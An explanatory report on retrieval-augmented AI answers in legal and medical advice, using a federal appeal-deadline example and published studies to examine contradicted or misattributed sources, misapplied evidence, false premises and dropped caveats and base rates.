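# Retrieval-augmented answers in advisory domains: dropped caveats, truncated context and answers beyond authorised scope

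## How a retrieval-augmented answer is produced and where advice can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. The term dates from 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as having become the default way to adapt a model to material it did not learn in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Companies and public bodies now use it to inform people about law, health, money and public services.

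A language model without retrieval answers from what it learned in training, called general or parametric knowledge, which is not updated after training ends. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, calls this a closed-book setting and RAG an open-book one. The comparison is a good one, partly because people also fail open-book exams when they open the book at the wrong page, stop reading before the exception, or write down what they remembered anyway.

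### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of the service collects documents, and software cuts them into chunks small enough to index and retrieve one by one. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, built such a system on 687 public health guidance documents from the UK Government, which came to 5,358 chunks, or about eight per document. They cut at headings and attached to each chunk the headings above it, so that a paragraph kept the title of the section it came from. Cruder systems cut after a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), which can break a passage in mid-thought. Operators have a reason to keep chunks short, because Feldman and colleagues found that the right chunk ranked much worse once it ran past 700 or 800 words. But shorter chunks are also more likely to separate a rule from its exception.

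To make the chunks searchable, an embedding model turns each one into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the same model converts the question, and the system ranks the chunks by how close their numbers are to it. An older method ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. Embeddings cope better with paraphrase and word-matching copes better with names and identifiers, so many systems run both and merge the two rankings. Feldman and colleagues merged them with this score for each chunk d:

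R(d) = α / (60 + r₁(d)) + (1 − α) / (60 + r₂(d))

Here r₁ is the chunk's position in the embedding ranking, r₂ is its position in the word ranking, and α is the weight on embeddings. With α at 0.75, a chunk ranked first by embedding and fifth by words scores about 0.0161, slightly higher than a chunk ranked third in both, which scores about 0.0159.

The best retriever in that study, which combined the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 with word-matching, ranked the right chunk first for 80% of the questions and in the top ten for 99%. But the task was rather easy. A language model had written each question from a single chunk, and only that chunk counted as right, so the test could not include questions that need two chunks, one with the rule and one with the exception.

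Because the top-ranked chunk is often the wrong one, systems put several of the highest-ranked chunks into the context. The context is all the text the model is given when it writes: the chunks, the user's question and the operator's instructions. Some systems reorder or trim the chunks first. For open-ended questions, Feldman and colleagues allowed up to 15 chunks and 10,000 tokens. Truncation is any loss of source text along the way, whether through chunking, ranking cut-offs or length limits.

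In the last step, the model writes its answer, usually with citations to the chunks. Nothing confines it to the context, so the answer may also draw on its general knowledge. Tang and colleagues point out that a citation may simply supply a source for an answer the model would have given anyway.

In newer, "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, writes the query, reads the results and decides whether to search again, rather than following an order fixed by the designer. This should help with cross-references, because a model that finds the words "except as provided in" can retrieve the other provision. But it can also stop searching too early and miss that provision.

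### When an answer is advice

Magesh and colleagues illustrate RAG with the year in which the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The system looks up the case and finds the date in the record, and the date is the same for everyone who asks. In an advisory domain, people act on the answer, and the right answer usually varies from person to person. The rules have exceptions, and which rule applies depends on facts about the person asking, some of which they may not have thought to mention.

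Magesh and colleagues note that retrieval by similarity can return a passage that closely resembles the question but does not apply because some special condition is not met. Where a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may also follow the general rule instead of the context, because it may have seen far more text about the general rule in training.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, test legal answers with a question about an appeal deadline that has all of these features. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026. The person asks whether they have 30 days to file a notice of appeal.

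Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1) sets the deadline for appeal. Subparagraph (A) sets 30 days for civil cases, but subparagraph (B) gives any party 60 days if one of the parties is the United States, a US agency or, in certain circumstances, a US officer or employee. A federal statute sets the same 60-day limit. The Department is a federal agency, so the person has until 30 June.

In the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), which gives the text as it stood on 23 March, the 30-day period in (A) applies "except as provided in" three other provisions. The first is 4(a)(1)(B), and the other two concern motions after judgment and appeals by people in prison. This wording still stands, because the only amendment to the appellate rules that the Supreme Court (2026) ordered for 1 December 2026 concerns a form about the appellant's finances. A system that retrieves only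 (A) therefore has the reference to (B) but not the text of the exception. If a model then answers "yes, 30 days", it has left out a qualification that was in its context.

Suppose the service answers yes. On day 40, 10 June, the user is still undecided, concludes that the time has run out and drops the case with 20 days left. Giving up would be premature even if the answer were right. Rule 4(a)(5) lets the district court extend the time if a party asks within 30 days after the deadline and shows excusable neglect or good cause, so the user could ask until day 60 under a 30-day deadline and until day 90 under the true one. But someone who believes the matter is closed has no reason to look up this rule. A lawyer would probably check the citation, but Taranukhin and Shwartz observe that people without lawyers may treat the answer as the best legal guidance available to them.

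An answer that gives too late a deadline for an appeal can do more damage than one that gives too early a deadline. In *Keith Bowles, Petitioner v. Harry Russell, Warden* (2007), the Supreme Court held that Bowles's late notice of appeal failed even though he had relied on the district court's order when he filed it. Relying on a chatbot's answer will not save a late appeal either.

Small changes in the facts change the deadline. The user would have had 30 days against a private company. If the user had filed a timely motion for a new trial, the period would restart when the court disposed of that motion. According to the Justice Department's manual for its own lawyers, the 30-day period also applies where the government represents a private individual, "such as a veteran". A veteran who sues the Department therefore has a different deadline from one whom government lawyers represent against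 a private party, but their questions may look so alike that a retriever could easily return the wrong rule.

### Faithful, correct, complete, authorised

"You have 30 days" is a bad answer to this user. It can be criticised on several grounds, and a system can pass on one while failing on another.

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be right or wrong on its own, and it is the unit to check. "You have 60 days from the entry of judgment, because the Department is a federal agency" contains three claims: that the period is 60 days, that it starts at the entry of judgment, and that the Department is a federal agency. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) describes a common procedure in which one language model splits another's answer into claims and judges, yes or no, whether the retrieved text supports each one.

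An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the retrieved text supports its claims, whether or not that text is true, current or complete. It is correct if its claims are true for the person asking, on the day they ask. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering for businesses, makes the same distinction, though there "correct" means only that the response contains the answer the benchmark expects. Suppose a user has 60 days to appeal, but the only retrieved text is a court leaflet that gives 30 days for civil appeals and mentions no exception. An answer of "30 days" would be faithful but wrong, while an answer of "60 days" from the model's general knowledge would be correct but unfaithful. Relying on general knowledge could produce a wrong figure for the next user, and neither user could trace the figure to a source.

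The rule's actual text makes a harder case than the leaflet. If the context contains only (A), an answer can faithfully say "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period". Telling the user "You have 30 days" is strictly unfaithful, because (A) makes an exception for the cases in (B) and nothing in the context shows that the user's case isn't one of them. A lenient checker might well pass it.

An answer is complete if it has no material omissions, meaning that it leaves out nothing that could change what a reasonable user does. "You have 60 days to appeal" is correct and faithful to (B), but it doesn't say when the 60 days start, so a user who counts from the day the judgment arrived in the post will get a deadline that is too late. Completeness also depends on what the answer is compared with. Feldman and colleagues asked whether each answer included all the key points from the guidance, but they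 used a language model to compare it with only a single chunk, so an exception in the neighbouring chunk did not count as missing.

Last, an answer is authorised if it stays within the sources, subjects and kinds of advice that the service may offer. Federal court clerks work under such limits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington tells people without a lawyer, in its *Pro Se Filer Legal Resources*, that staff may refer them to the rules and pass on certain deadlines from the case, but may not calculate response times or certain deadlines. The Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Legal Advice* page treats explaining what a specific rule means as legal advice, which federal law bars its clerk's staff from giving.

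Suppose a court put an assistant on its website and held it to the same limits. The assistant could tell our user that the deadline is 30 June, counting from the entry of judgment, and explain the effect of a motion for a new trial and how to ask for an extension. That answer would be complete but unauthorised. It could instead reply that it cannot work out deadlines and link to Rule 4. That reply would be authorised and contain nothing false, but it would leave the user little closer to knowing the deadline. The best such a service could do might be to show (A) and (B) side by side without applying either.

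### Six ways to mislead

The appeal question is enough to show each of the failures that matter most in advisory use.

1. The answer contradicts its source: the context contains (B), and the answer puts the period for agency cases at 30 days.
2. The answer drops a condition: the context contains both subparagraphs, and the answer mentions only the ordinary rule.
3. The model works from truncated text: (B) sits in a chunk that never reached the context.
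4. The model fills a gap with general knowledge: the retrieved pages contain no appeal deadline, and the model supplies one from training without telling the user.
5. The answer overstates certainty: under the rule a court *may* extend the time, and the answer promises that it will.
6. The answer goes beyond what the service may say: the assistant calculates a date when its operator allows it only to refer people to the rule.

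These failures overlap and can be impossible for a user to distinguish. The answer "yes, you have 30 days" may come from a misreading of (B), a dropped exception, a missing chunk or a figure from the model's training. The fix depends on the cause. A better index won't help, for example, if (B) was already in the model's context.

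## Answers that contradict or misattribute their sources

A retrieved source can be relevant, current and correct, and the answer can still misreport it. Suppose that in the appeal example the context contains all of Rule 4(a). The answer could go wrong in any of these ways:

- It contradicts the retrieved text, for instance by giving 30 days for agency cases despite (B).
- It is misgrounded, meaning that it cites a real source for something the source does not support. The answer correctly gives 60 days but cites Rule 4(a)(5), which is about extensions.
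- It applies true evidence to the wrong person, drug or rule. The answer quotes the 30-day period in (A) accurately, cites (A), and offers it to someone whose case falls under (B).

A user can catch a contradiction or a bad citation by reading the cited source. Misapplied evidence is harder to catch because the source does contain the words in the answer. The user would have to notice that those words concern someone else's case, when they came to the service to find out what applies to their own.

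### Commercial legal tools in 2024

Legal publishers have advertised RAG as a way to stop AI tools from making up law. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in a study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the evaluation, to show that they had not picked questions the tools had failed. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between 23 and 27 May. For comparison, they also tested the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval.

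The researchers graded every response by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Another grader, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in over one in six responses and Westlaw's tool in a third, which is where the often-quoted range of 17% to 33% comes from. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it often didn't answer. 62% of its responses were refusals or lacked citations, and nearly half of the rest contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and with proper citations, and Westlaw's tool 42%. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+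 AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the range is not an error rate for everyday legal questions. They also counted false statements whatever their origin and judged citations by whether the source was good law for the question, so the range does not measure how often answers contradicted the retrieved text. For example, an accurate summary of a case from the wrong state counted as misgrounded, even though it would be faithful to what the system had retrieved. The grading was lenient in one respect, since incomplete answers counted as correct if what they said was right.

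In one answer, Ask Practical Law AI misstated when people can sue the United States over wrongs by federal law enforcement officers. It said they can sue only if the officer was searching, seizing evidence or making an arrest. According to the Practical Law article it cited, the officer need not have been doing any of these things. Someone with a valid claim could trust the answer because of the citation and decide not to sue.

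A misgrounded answer from Lexis+ AI about police searches of cars stated that officers may carry out a limited search without a warrant when a driver can't produce identification. The rule comes from a California case called *Arturo D.*, but the answer cited *People v. Lopez*, a real case that discusses the rule and overturned it. A vendor could still call this citation "hallucination-free" in the sense that the link works. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. This seems right, since a lawyer can find out in seconds that a case does not exist but has to read *Lopez* to learn that it overturned the rule.

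Westlaw's tool misattributed a statement in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game Second Life. According to the tool, the court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced. Judges spend much of their opinions setting out arguments they later reject, so a system that fails to distinguish the parties' arguments from the court's conclusions can present the losing side's argument as law.

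Magesh and colleagues also compared the wrong answers with the documents each tool had retrieved to find the causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61% (a hallucination can have several causes). These figures are informed guesses, because the tools list the documents they retrieved but don't show which passages reached the model. If the figures are roughly right, better retrieval would have done little to reduce hallucinations in Westlaw's tool.

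### The tools that replaced them

None of these figures describes the tools lawyers use now. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, notes that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Both companies disputed the study. Thomson Reuters said its own testing had found a lower rate, but a commentator quoted by LLRX objects that the vendors relied on unpublished internal data.

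LLRX's evidence on CoCounsel is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026. A lawyer had filed a brief prepared with CoCounsel and left the checking to staff. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, so the failure did not end with the 2024 products. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the available studies that report rates for newer models test systems that researchers assembled themselves.

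### Counting claims and counting answers

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli analysed eight legal RAG systems in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026). Each system paired one of two retrievers, BM25 (which matches words) or E5 (which uses embeddings), with one of four models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B or Mixtral-8x7B. The questions came from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark the same researchers describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). It has 149 questions in English on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them.

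The answer-level hallucination rate, which is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, ranged from 8.3% for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code to 48.3% for E5 with Llama on the GDPR. The claim-level rate, which is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, was much lower. For example, E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR had an answer-level rate of 36.2% and a claim-level rate of 5.6%.

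Both figures describe the same answers. They differ because an answer from this system contained 9.5 claims on average, and one bad claim is enough to spoil it. If every answer had 9.5 claims and each claim failed independently 5.6% of the time, the share of answers with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.056)^9.5 ≈ 42%

The actual share is a little lower, partly because the errors were concentrated in some answers. Of the 54 affected answers, 32 had one hallucinated claim and one had eight.

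The answer-level rate matters more to someone acting on advice, but it favours short answers. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with GPT-4 both had an answer-level rate of 20.1%. The GPT-4 system made 6.9 claims per answer. The GPT-5 system made 17.9, and its share of wrong claims was half as large.

"Hallucinated" in these rates means unsupported or contradicted. An unsupported claim may be true, since models often add things they learned in training, whereas the source shows a contradicted claim to be false. Das and colleagues therefore also report "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the answer-level rate falls from 36.2% (54 answers) to 5.3% (about eight). This system appears to have added a good deal that its sources did not contain but seldom contradicted them.

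The strict rates are not reliable enough to show this. Under the stated definitions, every contradicted claim also counts towards the ordinary rate, so the strict rate can never exceed the ordinary rate. Yet on the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 has an ordinary answer-level rate of 8.3% and a strict rate of 16.6%. The strict rate is also higher for three other systems on the civil code and for one system on the GDPR. This could happen if claims were checked against different texts for the two rates, but then the difference between the rates would not isolate the unsupported claims.

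Another problem is that the automatic checker missed most contradictions. In the benchmark paper, Das and colleagues tested the checker, RefChecker running on GPT-4, against the legal expert's labels. The expert had found seven contradictions among 453 GDPR claims. RefChecker detected one of them, and only 2.6% of the claims it marked as contradictions were correctly marked. On the civil code, it detected eight of 24 contradictions.

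It also matters what text the checker compared the claims with. The ordinary claim-level rates match, figure for figure, a column in the benchmark paper that gives the share of claims supported neither by the reference answer nor by any retrieved chunk. A claim with either kind of support did not count as hallucinated. The other averages in that paper make it possible to work out where all the claims of E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR fell:

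| | A retrieved chunk supports the claim | No retrieved chunk supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer supports the claim | 50.9% | 8.6% |
| The reference answer does not support it | 34.8% | 5.6% |

Only the 5.6% in the last cell counts as hallucinated. The 8.6% above it matched the reference answer but had no support in the retrieved text, so about 14% of the claims were unfaithful, well over twice the reported rate. The 34.8% is more worrying for advice. Much of it may be harmless detail that the reference answer didn't need. But it would also include misapplied evidence, such as a 30-day deadline copied correctly from subparagraph (A) and given to someone who has 60 days, and such errors would not raise the hallucination rate.

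Das and colleagues repeated the analysis for six of the systems on 142 questions that an outside legal expert wrote, and concluded that the main trends held. That was true of the Llama systems, which again did badly. But the rate for BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the civil-code benchmark, rose from 8.3% of answers to 33.8%, while E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest rates on both laws, at 4.2% and 8.5%. A public body that used the benchmark to choose a system would have made a poor choice for these questions.

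### True evidence about the wrong drug

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) directly measures misapplied evidence in medicine. The title refers to answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as if it were about the drug in the question.

Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X works for a certain disease, and the retriever returns a trial of drug Y, which belongs to the same class. The model writes that treatment halved the relapse rate and cites the trial. A faithfulness checker passes the claim because the result appears in the retrieved text, and a citation checker confirms that the trial exists, but neither checks which drug the patients took. Strictly, "X halved the relapse rate" is not faithful to a trial of Y, so the flaw is in the checkers rather than the idea of faithfulness, but an operator who relies on those checkers will see a near-perfect score.

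Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions in combination so that the effect of each can be measured separately. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Models with extra medical training were worse at telling drugs apart, with rates of up to 86.7%.

The researchers then removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Misattribution disappeared, but the models made things up instead. A service that wants its model to say when it has no evidence will have to do so some way other than cleaning up the documents.

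The 87% figure comes from conditions designed to provoke the error. The team also tested a deployed system on 740 drug-disease pairs, which is a better guide to ordinary use, and the error rate was 7.8%, or about 58 pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, which are also the ones doctors most need to look up. A plausible reason is that less has been written about new drugs, so a search is more likely to return text about an older, related drug.

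This error seems easier to detect than most. A check of whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question caught 98.7% of cases, and 97% of the answers it flagged did contain the error. According to Caruzzo and colleagues, no evaluation framework included such a check as of July 2026.

Software can compare drug names, but legal rules and benefit entitlements often differ only in a condition, which is harder to compare. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) examined this problem in search agents, which are models that run their own searches. The researchers rewrote questions so that the right answer changed, then tested whether true evidence for a neighbouring question would mislead the agents. Accuracy fell, and agents gave the neighbouring question's answer. "30 days" is an answer of this kind, because it is correct for someone who has sued a private company. Instructing the agents to check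 the evidence against each constraint in the question reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The search environment was simulated, so the experiment shows how agents use such evidence but does not measure how often real searches return it.

### Questions built on a false premise

Sometimes the error starts with the user. Someone might ask "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" when the deadline is different, and a good answer has to correct the number. In a false-premise question, the error is an assumption, and answering the question as asked means accepting it. Das and colleagues give the example of a user who asks *how* the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but it has plenty of text about assessments and safeguards that a model can easily use to invent one.

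The studies disagree about how serious this is. Magesh and colleagues included 22 false-premise questions, and the tools were more accurate on these than on any other category of question. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases. Agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations. But the tools sometimes accepted false premises. When a question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI agreed and added false details.

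The benchmark by Das and colleagues contains only 13 false-premise questions, too few to rank systems. On the five about the civil code, a single bad answer moves the hallucination rate by 20 points. GPT-5's rate on these was between 0% and 20%, and BM25 with Mixtral got all five wrong. The expert's own questions are a better test because they include many more false premises, and on those GPT-5 hallucinated in 23% to 39% of its answers, depending on the retriever and the law. On the GDPR, all six systems had a higher hallucination rate for false-premise questions than for either of the other two categories.

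Some of the disagreement may come from the premises. One question in Magesh and colleagues' study supposes that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on a solar panel. A model could probably reject that premise without consulting legal sources. The public registry is a more realistic mistake for an advisory service to encounter, because it sounds like something a data protection law would contain. People without legal training will make such mistakes more often than lawyers, and they are less likely to notice when an answer is based on them.

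### When training outweighs the text

A model can also answer incorrectly when the question is good and the right passage is in its context. It generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the probability of each depends on both the context and what the model learned in training. The answer can therefore state a rule that was common in the training data instead of the one in the passage.

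In Magesh and colleagues' study, Ask Practical Law AI stated in 2024 that courts assess abortion restrictions before viability by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The tool cited three Practical Law articles that all discuss the change, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model may have followed its training data over these articles, since decades of legal writing had treated the old standard as the law. The relevant paragraphs may also never have reached the model, but the researchers could not see which passages it received.

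To find out how often this happens, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split questions into facets, the smaller questions that must be answered to reach the full answer. They obtained 11,007 facets from 1,500 medical questions and 24,039 from 3,000 questions in HotpotQA, a general-knowledge benchmark built on Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each facet in three modes: from the retrieved evidence only, from evidence and general knowledge, and with no evidence.

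Comparing the modes suggests where an answer came from. If the model fails with evidence only but succeeds when it may use what it learned in training, Elchafei and colleagues classify the evidence as "overridden". They classified it this way for 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA facets. Retrieval found nothing relevant for only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively. They conclude that models failing to use good evidence is a much bigger problem than retrieval failing to find it. They attribute the higher overridden rate on HotpotQA to the amount of Wikipedia material in training data, which would make what models learned about its subjects harder to displace.

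The conclusion goes further than the method allows. In the paper's worked example, the model has to name a Heisman Trophy winner who had earlier played for Oklahoma in the 1951 Sugar Bowl. It declined to answer when restricted to the evidence, but correctly named Billy Vessels when allowed to use its own knowledge. Elchafei and colleagues count both facets as overridden, although they note that for one of them the evidence was insufficient to support the answer. The model correctly filled a gap in the evidence without contradicting any passage. So 28.4% cannot be the rate at which models contradict the passages they are given, and the true rate may be far lower.

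The same paper also gives an example of the reverse. When asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without documents but switched to "Bosnian" when given them. An instruction to trust the retrieved text over everything else would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. It is probably still worthwhile for a service that can vouch for its documents.

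Even when given the right documents, systems can make claims that those documents don't support. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4-E4B and Qwen 3.5-9B on 532 questions about Canadian case law. When the systems did their own retrieval, the retrieved text did not support 23% to 29% of their claims. When the researchers supplied only text from the cases that the benchmark's experts had relied on, the figure was still 20% to 25%.

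Some of these unsupported claims were reasonable summaries or conclusions. Zhao and colleagues sorted by hand 25 unsupported claims from Gemma's answers in the second test. They judged more than half to be real errors, including legal tests applied wrongly and statements attributed to the wrong document. Gemma made these errors even though the right cases were in its context.

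## Answers that leave out conditions and exceptions

An answer can mislead by omitting a condition, even if every sentence in it is true and comes from the right source. The omission is harder for a user or checker to find than a false claim, because the missing condition does not appear in the text.

A qualification is a condition, exception, threshold, hedge or limit that changes when or how far a statement holds. A dropped qualification is one that the model had in its context but left out of its answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a category for answers that are correct and come from the right documents but leave out "critical details".

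Leaving hedges aside, the missing detail can be of several kinds:

- An exception takes some cases out of a general rule. The answer gives the 30-day period for civil appeals and omits the 60 days for cases against a federal agency.
- An eligibility condition limits who can use a right or claim a benefit. The answer tells someone who has missed the deadline that the court can extend it, but not that they must show excusable neglect or good cause.
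- A threshold is a number at which the rule changes. A benefit is closed to anyone with savings above a set amount, and the answer lists every criterion except that one.
- Some figures hold only for a certain population. The answer gives a normal range for a blood test and omits that the range depends on age and sex.
- A base rate is how often something happens at all. The answer lists what can go wrong in an operation but not how rarely it does.
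- Sometimes experts dispute whether the thing exists. The answer lists the symptoms of a condition that many doctors don't accept as a disease.

According to ARY News' *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* (2026), the Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with search results, gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with an abnormal result could have concluded that they were healthy. Google then appears to have removed the Overviews for two of the questions. Android Authority pointed out that the removal covered only specific phrases, so it may not have helped people who worded the question differently.

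### Why support for every sentence is not enough

A vendor could defend all of these answers with one argument:

1. An answer is made up of claims.
2. If the retrieved text supports every claim in an answer, the answer is faithful.
3. The retrieved text supports every claim in this answer.
4. So this answer is faithful, and the user learns from it what they would have learned from the source.

Some developers do not count omissions as errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an LLM judge used in production to compare clinical notes with transcripts. They tell the judge not to treat information missing from the note as an error or flag it. The rule is understandable because a note is supposed to be much shorter than the conversation, but it also lets through a note that omits the patient's allergy.

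Establishing that every claim is supported is harder than it looks, because new information can invalidate a conclusion drawn from a rule with exceptions. Given only a rule of 30 days for civil appeals, it is reasonable to conclude that this user has 30 days. That conclusion no longer follows once the context includes the exception for federal agencies and the fact that the user sued one. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. Mathematical proof is different because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. A checker that looks for one passage to back each claim will find the general rule and stop there. To catch the error, it would have to compare "you have 30 days" with everything in the context, including the user's description of the case.

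Even if the model falls back on the strictly faithful answer "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period", the user still believes they have 30 days.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 why people draw such conclusions. Conversation depends on listeners assuming that the speaker is trying to help, and Grice described what they expect as four maxims. A helpful speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), says only what they have good evidence for (quality), keeps to the point (relation) and is clear (manner). Listeners use these expectations to infer things the speaker didn't say. If someone asks how long they have to appeal and the reply mentions one period, they infer that it applies to them, because otherwise it would be irrelevant. They also infer that they don't need to know about any other period, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned it.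 Readers can draw the same inferences from a model's answer even when nothing in it was meant to mislead, and a fluent answer with citations probably encourages them to do so.

An answer that leaves out base rates misleads only through what readers infer from it. "Complications include bleeding and infection" is true however rare the complications are, so checking it against the source will not reveal a false statement. But a patient who asks about an operation and gets a list of complications without numbers may well assume that they are likely.

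An answer about a disputed medical condition can leave out the dispute. "Symptoms of adrenal fatigue include tiredness" assumes that adrenal fatigue exists, which may contradict the source. A checker could catch this if it treated the assumption as a separate claim, but one that splits sentences into explicit claims would probably list only the symptom.

The vendor can defend only the first half of the conclusion and classify omissions as failures of completeness, not faithfulness. That is a sensible use of the terms, but then even a perfect faithfulness score is no evidence that the answer includes the exception.

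### What two search engines left out

The most direct evidence on dropped qualifications comes from Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), whose position paper *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* draws on Grice and appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. They put 178 health queries to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity, a search engine that answers by RAG and was running the model llama-3.1-sonar-huge-128k-online. They collected Perplexity's answers on one day and Google's once a day for three days. Google showed an Overview for 83% of the searches, and at least once for every query.

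For the first part, the researchers chose 13 diagnoses that are largely regarded as controversial in the medical literature, including adrenal fatigue, chronic Lyme disease and wind turbine syndrome. They searched for each diagnosis by name and then for its symptoms, in two wordings. The second part covered 28 procedures, from breast biopsies to heart transplants. They asked about each procedure's complications in up to three wordings, and also asked why it was safe and why it was dangerous.

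| Share of queries where the answer mentioned | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| the dispute, when the query was the condition's name | 100% | 100% |
| the dispute, when the query asked for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| any statistics on how often complications occur | 4% | 5% |
| benefits, when the query asked for complications | 6% | 10% |

Both engines reported the controversy every time someone searched for a condition's name alone, so they could find it. They often left it out when the user already took the condition for granted, though that user needs it more. In at least one case, Shoenfeld's syndrome, the sources for the list of symptoms mentioned the controversy and the answer dropped it. For other conditions, the query about symptoms may have retrieved different pages. The sample is also small, since Perplexity's 69% is 18 of 26 queries, and those 26 were 13 pairs of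 near-duplicates.

Of Perplexity's answers to the 83 queries about complications, about four included any statistics and about eight mentioned a benefit. These figures are so low that the sample size matters less. The answers left out benefits even where the sources emphasised them over minimal risks.

Leaving out a base rate can mislead readers. The answer to a search for common failures of mesh hernia surgery listed the most common failures without saying how many operations fail. Suppose that 5% of operations fail and that infection, the most common failure, accounts for 40% of failures. Infection then affects only 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of patients.

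The questions about safety and danger produced answers from largely different sources. Wong and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages that two answers both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap in cited pages was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If every answer had cited ten pages, two answers would have shared about three pages on Google and about five on Perplexity. Even when two answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it. A patient deciding on a double mastectomy needs to know both the risks and the benefits, but from one *Medical News Today* page, the answer on danger used the added risks of infection, bleeding and blood clots, while the answer on safety used the reduction in cancer risk for people with mutations such as BRCA1 or BRCA2.

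An answer to "should i get double mastectomy" was more misleading. It stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the possibility of cancer returning. That is an accurate report of patients' reasons, so a sentence-by-sentence check would pass the answer. But according to the cited source, the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. A reader without such a mutation would naturally infer that the operation would help them too, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning patients' reasons. They might then have major surgery for a benefit that the source rules out.

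The study has several limits. The researchers generated the queries from templates with physicians' advice, but patients may not often type "why is hysterectomy dangerous". They used GPT-4o (the version of 20 November 2024) to label whether each answer mentioned the dispute, the statistics or the benefits, then spot-checked the labels and resolved the doubtful ones. They did not test what readers concluded from the answers, so the claim that missing facts mislead patients rests on Grice and on clinical experience. Both engines have changed since the study, so the percentages don't describe what either does today.

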